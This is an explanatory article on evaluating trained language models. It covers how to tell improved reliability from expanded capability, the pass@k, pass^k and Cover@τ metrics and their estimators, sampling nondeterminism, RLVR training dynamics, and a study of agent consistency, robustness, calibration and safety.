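# Telling Improved Reliability from Expanded Capability in Trained AI Models

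## What a higher test score can mean

Developers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, by giving them sets of tasks and counting the correct answers. Scores usually rise after further training, and they can rise in two ways. The model may succeed more often at tasks it could already do some of the time, which is called sharpening, or it may begin to do tasks it couldn't do before, which is called expansion. An average score combines the two effects, so it can't show how much of each has occurred.

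Suppose a model attempts each of ten tasks many times and gets 40% of its attempts right on average. Further training raises the average to 60%. Either of the two trained models below would produce that result.

| Task | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| 4 | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 6 | 40% | 70% | 40% |
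| 7 | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **60%** | **60%** |

Model A can do the same seven tasks as the original model. It now does five of them almost every time, but it still can't do tasks 8 to 10 at all. Model B is no more reliable than the original on those seven tasks, and its whole gain comes from tasks 8 to 10.

### Why the same model gives different answers

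The table gives percentages rather than a simple pass or fail because of how language models write. A model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the step.

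A model given the same prompt twice will sample different tokens each time. This hardly matters in a short phrase, but a solution to a hard mathematics problem may be thousands of tokens long. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one early word can lead the whole solution toward a right or wrong answer.

A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws tokens other than the most likely one. The model gives each token a raw score u. The probability of token i is exp(uᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens, where τ is the temperature. A τ below 1 widens the gaps between the scores. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the top word's probability rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10 it falls to 0.27, only slightly above the probabilities of the other three words.

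A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large open model at temperature 0, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result slightly, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the engineers made the arithmetic independent of server load, all 1,000 texts were identical.

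One attempt can't settle whether a model is able to do a task, but evaluators can estimate a success rate by running the task many times and counting the correct attempts. The success rate is the probability that one attempt by a given model at a given task is correct under stated sampling settings. The settings are part of the definition because changing the temperature, for example, can change the success rate. Outside testers can't always choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (2026) tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, so a test of those models measures success rates at whatever setting Anthropic has picked.

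Many tests run each task only once, so a higher score can be luck. The original model in the table averages 40%, but if it were run once on each of the ten tasks, it would score 60% or better about one time in nine without any training. Larger tests reduce this error but don't remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000 runs of agents (models that use tools over many steps) on a benchmark of real software bugs. The score from a single run per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and it still varied at temperature 0. The paper notes that tools and timing can also change between runs. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore be due to chance rather than sharpening or expansion.

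### Ways to raise a score

Researchers measure improvement against the base model, which is the model before the training step under study. The base model has usually already been pretrained to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, and has often had some further training to follow instructions. To mark the models' answers, researchers can use a verifier, an automatic check that marks each attempt right or wrong. Examples include an answer key or a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should).

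Repeated sampling gives the same model more attempts at a task. Its success rate per attempt doesn't change, but the chance of at least one correct answer goes up. For task 7, where the success rate is 30%, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance. Somebody still has to pick out the correct answer, which is easy with a verifier. Without one, the user must fall back on a method such as choosing the most common answer.

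Prompting changes the text that a model receives, for example by listing the permitted answers or including a few worked examples. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so any improvement must come from what was already in the weights and the information in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin point out that examples with wrong answers can still raise scores. This suggests that examples often help more by showing the type of task and the form of the answer than by teaching the answers.

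In supervised fine-tuning, trainers collect tasks with good responses and adjust the model's weights so that it gives the tokens of those responses a higher probability. Pretraining also trains the model to predict the next token, but fine-tuning uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The score would rise if the model learned something trivial, such as putting its final answer in the place the verifier checks, but it would also rise if the model learned a method it never had.

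Distillation trains a model on answers or reasoning that a stronger model wrote. The weaker model can imitate solutions it might never have produced by itself, so expanded capability is more plausible here than with most methods. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a small mathematics model with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled version solved clearly more problems and kept its lead as the number of attempts per problem grew.

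Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems and a verifier but no written solutions. It became widely known when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1* that rewarding correct outcomes could lead a model to reason at length. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quoted a researcher who thought almost all that year's reinforcement learning on language models might have drawn on DeepSeek-R1 in some way.

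In each round of the RLVR loop, the model writes a group of attempts at one problem, say eight. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose two pass, so the group's average reward is 0.25. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each attempt's score is its reward minus that average, so the two that passed score +0.75 and the six that failed score −0.25. The training step then adjusts the weights to make the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less so. The updated model repeats the process on another problem.

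When every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt passes, all the scores are zero and the group provides no training signal. On task 7 in the table, a group of eight contains at least one success 94% of the time. On tasks 8 to 10 it never does, so practice on those tasks can't improve the model's performance on them. If RLVR is to make them solvable, the skill has to come from practice on other problems.

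What a model learns on some problems can carry over to others. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained very small models on text puzzles in which the usual tool for an obstacle sometimes stops working and the solution is to switch to another tool. In one run, the model never tried the switch on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general rule from the other obstacles.

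RLVR maximises the average reward over the training problems, which is the average success rate. Model A and Model B are equally good by that measure, so the objective favours neither. It also doesn't protect tasks that the base model could already do. Yue and colleagues plotted the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of quantitative problems before and after RLVR. Afterwards, more problems had rates near 100% and fewer had rates around 10% or 20%, much as in Model A, but more problems also had a rate of zero. A measured zero means the model never succeeded in the attempts they ran, so it may still be able to solve some of those problems, though very rarely. Gains on other problems can offset such losses in the average. If training had pushed task 7 down to zero, Model A would still have scored 54%.

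Researchers disagree about how far this pattern holds for RLVR in general. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from a test on its own models that RLVR improves reliability without expanding capability. *KARL* (2026), however, describes a trained agent that did better with two attempts per problem than its base model did with sixteen.

### Why the difference matters

An agent that works unattended has to get things right every time, because nobody is there to catch its failures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate. Given three attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but its chance of handling three requests in a row without a mistake is only 34.3%. Someone who runs an agent unattended therefore needs sharpening. A company that hands over only tasks with a success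 rate of 90% or more could give Model A five of the ten tasks in the table, and Model B none. Even Model A might not be reliable enough, because at 95% per attempt the chance of ten successes in a row is about 60%.

A higher average score may barely increase the number of tasks solved by someone who can retry and check the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) ties the choice of measure to the product's purpose, since some tools need only one success while customer-facing agents have to behave consistently. For example, a programmer with good unit tests who allows ten attempts at each task can expect to solve 6.96 of the ten tasks with the original model, 7.00 with Model A and 9.96 with Model B. Model A therefore solves almost no additional tasks, despite its 20-point gain in the average score. It does reduce the number of attempts needed, with task 7 taking 1.7 on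 average instead of 3.3. That may matter a lot if each attempt takes hours of computing or a person has to check the results.

A safety assessment is harder because it concerns models that don't exist yet. El Filali and Bedar cite Anthropic's definition of an evaluation as a test meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. For that purpose, the assessor needs to know the model's current score, its latent ability (what it could do but doesn't show under ordinary prompting), and how much a determined user could bring out with better prompts, more attempts or a little further training. A success rate of one in a thousand on a dangerous task would barely register in an average score, but somebody with a verifier and a training budget could use those rare successes as a starting point.

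The puzzle experiments give some idea of how the training budget affects what a model learns. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict whether a training run would pick up a rare move from the number of groups expected to contain a success with it. About 35 such groups gave even odds. When the move made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions in the pretraining data, none of 90 runs learned it on the standard budget. At 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as much training. These models had at most 85 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and there is no reason to expect the figure of 35 to apply to larger models, though the dependence on budget probably does, given how the training loop works. An assessor who reports that further training failed to bring out an ability should therefore say how much training that was.

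A score of zero also needs checking. Anthropic's engineers write that when a frontier model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is usually broken. For instance, its tests may require a file in a location that isn't given in the instructions. An assessor has to rule out a broken task before treating the zero as good news.

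## Measuring success over repeated attempts

Two measures extend the average score to repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged in the same way. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and how much each changes depends on how the successes are spread across tasks.

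Both measures can be written in terms of p, a model's success rate on a task. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds in every other case. All k succeed with probability p^k. This gives:

- pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

The attempts have to be independent. If an agent can read notes from its earlier attempts, or works in a database that those attempts altered, the formulas no longer hold.

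For the ten tasks in the earlier table, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 and pass^1 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| pass@10 | 69.6% | 70.0% | 99.6% |
| pass^10 | 1.7% | 27.8% | 2.3% |

Model A improved on pass^10 and Model B on pass@10. The sampling budget is the number of attempts allowed per task, and coverage is the share of tasks solved at least once within that budget. Pass@k is the expected coverage for a budget of k.

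Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the formulas have to be applied to each task before averaging. Models A and B both average 60%, and using that average gives 0.6^10, or 0.6%, which is wrong for both models and hides the difference between them.

### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Testers don't know p. They have c successes in n runs of a task, with n at least as large as k. The standard estimates for one task are:

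- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The tester computes the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks.

The formulas count groups of k runs. For k = 2, 10 runs form 45 possible pairs. If 8 of the 10 runs succeeded, both runs succeeded in 28 pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or about 62%. Both runs failed in one pair, so the estimate of pass@2 is 44/45, or about 98%.

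Both estimators are unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the whole test, the estimates would average out to the true value. Any group of k runs consists of k independent attempts, so the probability that they all succeed is p^k. The expected share of all-success groups is therefore also p^k. The groups overlap, so their results are correlated, but correlation doesn't change the expected value of an average. By the same argument, the expected share of all-failure groups is (1 − p)^k, so the expected value of the pass@k estimate is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

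*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) proves the pass@k result by algebra. It multiplies C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) by the probability of exactly c successes, C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), and sums over every possible c. The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, c), so (1 − p)^k can be factored out of the sum. The remaining terms are the probabilities of each possible number of successes in n − k runs, which add up to 1, so the whole sum equals (1 − p)^k.

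Substituting c/n for p gives biased estimates. Suppose that p is 0.5 and the tester makes two runs to estimate pass^2, whose true value is 0.25. The chances of zero, one and two successes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Substitution gives 0, 0.25 and 1 in those cases, which averages 0.375, while the standard estimator gives 0, 0 and 1, which averages 0.25. Substitution overestimates pass^2 because it amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count the same success twice. It underestimates pass@2, averaging 0.625 when the true value is 0.75. Chen and colleagues found that this underestimate persists even when n is more than five times k. It shrinks as n grows, so a model can appear to improve because the tester ran it more often.

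An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its pass^8 estimate is C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

Ten runs can produce only four different estimates of pass^8. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would get them this often:

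| Successes in 10 runs | Estimate of pass^8 | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% |

These estimates average 16.8%, but their standard deviation is 30 percentage points. The shortcut is no better, since it averages 28.7% for the same agent. Ten runs of a single task are too few to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row precisely, though averaging over many tasks cancels much of the noise.

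The same problem affects AgentWorld's own results. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent on a refund task 16 times with each of several kinds of simulated user. Its success rates ranged from 0.88 (14 successes) to 0.94 (15 successes). That one extra success raised the estimate of pass^8 from 0.23 to 0.50.

### How the measures came into use

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Chen and colleagues credit it to Kulal and colleagues, who in 2019 generated k programs per problem and counted a problem as solved if any program passed its unit tests. When only k programs are generated, each problem scores either 0 or 1, so the average is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs for each of 164 hand-written Python problems and used the estimator above. Their largest Codex model, an early OpenAI system trained on public code, scored 28.8% at k = 1, 46.8% at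 k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100.

They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because the more varied attempts at a higher temperature are more likely to include a correct one. The values of p change with temperature, so a curve that uses the best temperature at each k doesn't reflect a single set of them. The formulas in this section link different values of k only when the sampling settings stay the same.

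Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. A small model, Pythia-160M, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a larger model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best system allowed a single attempt scored 43%. On most tasks, the logarithm of coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) roughly followed a·k^b, where a and b are constants fitted to the data, although some curves fitted poorly. More attempts did not help the eight Pythia models with competitive programming, where none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

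Customer service needs a different measure, because an agent can't give each customer ten tries and keep the best one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, in *τ-bench*, a test in which an agent handles returns, exchanges and flight changes for a simulated customer. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. The customer's messages vary from run to run, though the request is the same. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

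If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its actual pass^8 was much higher, which suggests that it completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced G-Pass@k to cover the cases between one success and all successes. It is the probability that at least a chosen share τ of k attempts succeed. (This τ is a threshold between 0 and 1, not the temperature from the previous section.) G-Pass@k equals pass@k when τ is close to 0, because one success is enough, and equals pass^k when τ is 1, because every attempt has to succeed.

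They ran each model 48 times on a set of competition and exam mathematics problems and estimated the results for k = 16. The threshold affected which model came out ahead:

| Model | One attempt at temperature 0 | At least half of 16 correct | At least three quarters correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.7% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
| Mistral Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

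Qwen was ten points ahead on single attempts, but Mistral was four points ahead when all 16 answers had to be right.

Measuring both pass@k and pass^k can also help show what a round of training did. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 simulated business tasks. The average success rate rose by between 4 and 15 points in all five business areas. The difference in pass@5 wasn't statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same before and after, while the estimates of pass^k were higher after training. This looks like Model A, whose gains came from tasks it could already do. Milletarì and Kundu add that pass@k describes sampling from the current model and doesn't set a limit on what further training could achieve.

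### Cover@τ and its link to pass@k

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ. It depends only on this threshold, whereas G-Pass@k also depends on the number of attempts. In the ten-task example, if a company hands over only tasks with a success rate of at least 90%, the share it hands over is Cover@0.9, which is 50% for Model A and 0% for Model B. At a threshold of 0.5, Model B scores higher, with 80% compared with 70% for Model A.

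Cover@τ is defined by tasks' true success rates, which testers have to estimate. With ten runs per task, a task whose true rate is exactly 80% will have a measured rate below a 0.8 threshold 32% of the time.

Plotting Cover@τ for every τ from 0 to 1 gives a curve that starts at 100% and can only fall. The curve contains everything needed to work out pass@k. The derivation takes four steps:

1. For one task with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Think of this as a function of the success rate. It is 0 when the rate is 0, and its slope at a rate of τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1).
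2. The value of the function at p is the total of its slope from 0 up to p. In symbols, 1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.
3. The integral can run all the way from 0 to 1 if the slope is multiplied by a switch that equals 1 when p is at least τ and 0 otherwise.
4. Now average over all the tasks. The slope is the same for every task, so only the switch needs averaging. Its average is the share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ, which is Cover@τ.

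The result is:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

So pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) add up to 1 over the range from 0 to 1.

When k is 1, the weight is 1 at every threshold, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. For example, a task with a success rate of 70% counts toward Cover@τ at every threshold up to 0.7, so it contributes 0.7 to the area before averaging across tasks.

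As k grows, the weight moves toward τ = 0. The share of the weight below a threshold τ is 1 − (1 − τ)^k, so 90% lies below 0.25 at k = 8, and more than 99% lies below 0.05 at k = 100. Raising a task's success rate from 50% to 95% therefore barely changes its pass@100, while raising it from 0% to 5% increases its pass@100 from 0% to more than 99%. As k approaches infinity, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with a success rate above zero. Dragoi and colleagues consider this misleading for problems with short numerical answers, where a lucky guess is enough to put the rate above zero.

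The same derivation, starting from p^k, shows that pass^k is also a weighted average of this curve, with weights kτ^(k−1). As k grows, the weight shifts toward τ = 1, so pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the model never fails.

Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models, here called Model C and Model D. Model C succeeds half the time on every task, while Model D always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest.

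| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.5 |
| pass^8 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Cover@τ for τ above 0, up to 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@τ for τ above 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

The areas under the two Cover@τ curves are equal, which is why the models have the same pass@1. Someone with a verifier and eight attempts per task would much prefer Model C, which would solve nearly every task. Retrying never helps Model D. But someone who needs eight correct results in a row would prefer Model D, provided they can find out which half of the tasks it can solve.

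### Why pass@k curves can cross

One model can score higher than another at small k but lower at large k. Suppose a test has two tasks. Before training, a model succeeds 20% of the time on each. After training, it succeeds 80% of the time on one and never on the other.

| k | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.6% |
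| 4 | 59.0% | 49.9% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 50.0% |

Training doubled the average success rate, yet the untrained model has higher coverage from four attempts onward. This follows from the Cover@τ curves. For thresholds up to 0.2, the untrained model covers both tasks and the trained model covers one. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the trained model covers one task and the untrained model covers none. Each model leads by 50 percentage points in its range, so the model whose range carries more weight has higher coverage. At k = 3, 48.8% of the weight lies below 0.2 and 50.4% lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the trained model is narrowly ahead. At k = 4, the figures are 59.0% and 40.8%, so the untrained model is ahead.

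Pass@k curves can cross only if the Cover@τ curves do too. Dragoi and colleagues prove that a model whose Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold also has a pass@k at least as high for every k. But Cover@τ curves can cross even when pass@k curves don't. Those of Models C and D cross at 0.5, although Model C's pass@k is never below Model D's.

Researchers have observed crossings like this after RLVR, but a crossing doesn't prove that training has made a task impossible for the model. Suppose the trained model succeeds 1% of the time on the second task instead of never. The curves still cross between k = 3 and k = 4, even though the model can do both tasks. With 500 attempts, its pass@k reaches 99.7%.

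### Finding a correct answer and picking it out

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but a user who wants one answer also has to pick out a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows which attempts are correct. They generated 100 programs per problem with a version of Codex that had received further training. Choosing a program that passed the unit tests solved 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt.

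Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it needs no verifier. It works well when the wrong answers are scattered. If the correct answer comes up 20% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, a vote over 100 attempts will nearly always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, the vote will usually pick that answer, and more attempts make that mistake more likely. Pass@100 is almost 100% in both cases.

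Best-of-n makes n attempts and keeps the one that scores highest. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to judge answers. Best-of-n's success depends on the scoring method as well as on the model that writes the answers.

Brown and colleagues compared these methods with pass@k on a set of mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, or a vote weighted by the reward model's scores was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A result from majority voting or best-of-n therefore shouldn't be compared with another model's pass@k.

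Even with a verifier, pass@k is only as accurate as the checks. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. A faulty program might pass such tests by luck, and drawing more samples makes this more likely. Their results were similar after they removed those problems. Verifiers can also reject correct programs. In a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

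### Unit tests are not attempts

The estimators require n to be the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; not the paper on Cover@τ with the same short title) describes benchmark code that instead sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that passed. These tests all check the same program, so they aren't separate attempts, and one mistake can make many of them fail together.

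In their example, two agents each submit one program. One program passes 4 of its 10 tests and the other passes 2 of its 5. Both pass 40% of their tests, and both fail the task, since a correct program has to pass every test. Putting the test counts into the pass@5 formula gives 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.976 for the program with ten tests. The program with five tests scores 1.000 because it failed only three, so any selection of five tests includes a pass. The formula therefore gives two failed attempts very high scores, with the higher score going to the program with fewer tests.

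Jiang and colleagues then simulated three agents making eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The mistaken method gave scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while the correct method gave scores between 0 and 0.13. Because the agents were simulated and the faulty code was part of the researchers' own test framework, the experiment shows how large the error can be but not how common it is. The researchers also ran a real coding agent once on each of five software bugs. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully fixed only one bug.

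Chen and colleagues avoided scoring programs by the share of unit tests passed. An earlier benchmark reported that figure alongside the share of problems fully solved, because so few programs passed every test that the stricter score was hard to measure. A rise in the share of tests passed may indicate progress, but it doesn't show that a model solves more tasks or solves them more often.

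## Reliability and how it differs from accuracy

Pass^k measures how often a model succeeds on all k attempts at a task, but people call systems reliable or unreliable for other reasons too. An agent may do well until a customer words a request differently, or it may fail rarely but delete a database when it does. Accuracy, the average success rate over a set of tasks, doesn't show any of this.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate four properties that recur in the safety rules of industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

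- Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. An airline agent that approves a refund request in three runs and denies the same request in two others is inconsistent.
- Robustness means that changes which shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request or a tool that briefly stops responding, don't make the agent fail.
- Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. A code reviewer whose "90% confident" warnings are right only 55% of the time lacks this property.
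- Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm. Two file-management agents may both complete 80% of their tasks, but one misnames a folder when it fails and the other permanently deletes documents.

Consistency and robustness are most relevant to distinguishing sharpening from expansion. Reliability here means how dependably a model succeeds at a task across repeated runs and harmless changes in conditions. Predictability and safety help people decide when to trust an agent and what to let it do, but they don't determine how often it succeeds.

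Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For an agent that repeats one task, pass^k is close to this definition, with the number of attempts in place of the period. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the definition doesn't yet fit agents in general, because nobody can list in advance the requests, websites and tools an agent will meet, and because it is unclear whether a correct result reached by an unsafe route counts as a failure. They offer their own measures as a working substitute.

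### How the study worked

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each benchmark had one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions.

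Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those ran at their providers' defaults. They then changed the conditions:

- GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- A program injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls.
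- Another program changed the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

The main formulas give scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

- Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded.
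- Robustness to a change is the accuracy with the change divided by the accuracy without it, capped at 1. The robustness score averages this ratio over rewordings, faults and format changes.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. A task's worst violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

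The full consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, the agent's actions and its use of resources. For actions, it compares which kinds the agent takes and in what order. For resources such as time and money, it uses e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average.

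### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists 15 agents with accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Those two ranges aren't directly comparable. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.92 for robustness because robustness measures only how far accuracy falls from its starting level. An overall score that includes such high values for weak agents has much less room to rise than accuracy does, so the separate scores are more informative.

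Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. According to the paper, the newest models don't reliably improve on both benchmarks, although the four most accurate agents in the tracker have the four highest scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. Agents were more consistent in the mix of actions they took (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Costs also varied between runs, especially on GAIA.

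Most agents coped well with faults, and 11 of the 15 scored at least 0.97, but the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the program retries a faulty call up to three times before it returns an error, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding. About one fault in ten gets past the retries, so agents have to handle an error in roughly 2% of tool calls.

Rewording lowered performance more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. It hurt several models badly on GAIA but had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading on GAIA can start an entirely different web search, while customer-service tools leave fewer ways to go wrong. Chance may explain part of the losses, because a lucky run on the original wording can lower the score, but a lucky run on the new wording can't raise it above the cap of 1.

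Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, was noticeably better in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.80 for calibration but only 0.54 for discrimination, where random ratings would score 0.5. A user could estimate roughly how often this agent succeeds overall from its confidence ratings, but could learn almost nothing from them about which tasks it will fail.

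Some apparent overconfidence comes from faulty tests. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set of 50, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency was not reliably better on the verified tasks.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. Depending on the agent, 67% to 99% of tasks had no violation, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the paper lists as a limitation.

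Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more from run to run. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their temperature settings differed, which complicates the comparison.

The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and a different scaffold could change the results. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that testing at a temperature of zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

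### Consistent failure

The outcome-consistency score measures repeatability, so a model that fails every time gets full marks. The formula can also be written as 1 − 4p(1 − p). The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. It is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. Pass^k, by contrast, rises only with success:

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
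|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59.0% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

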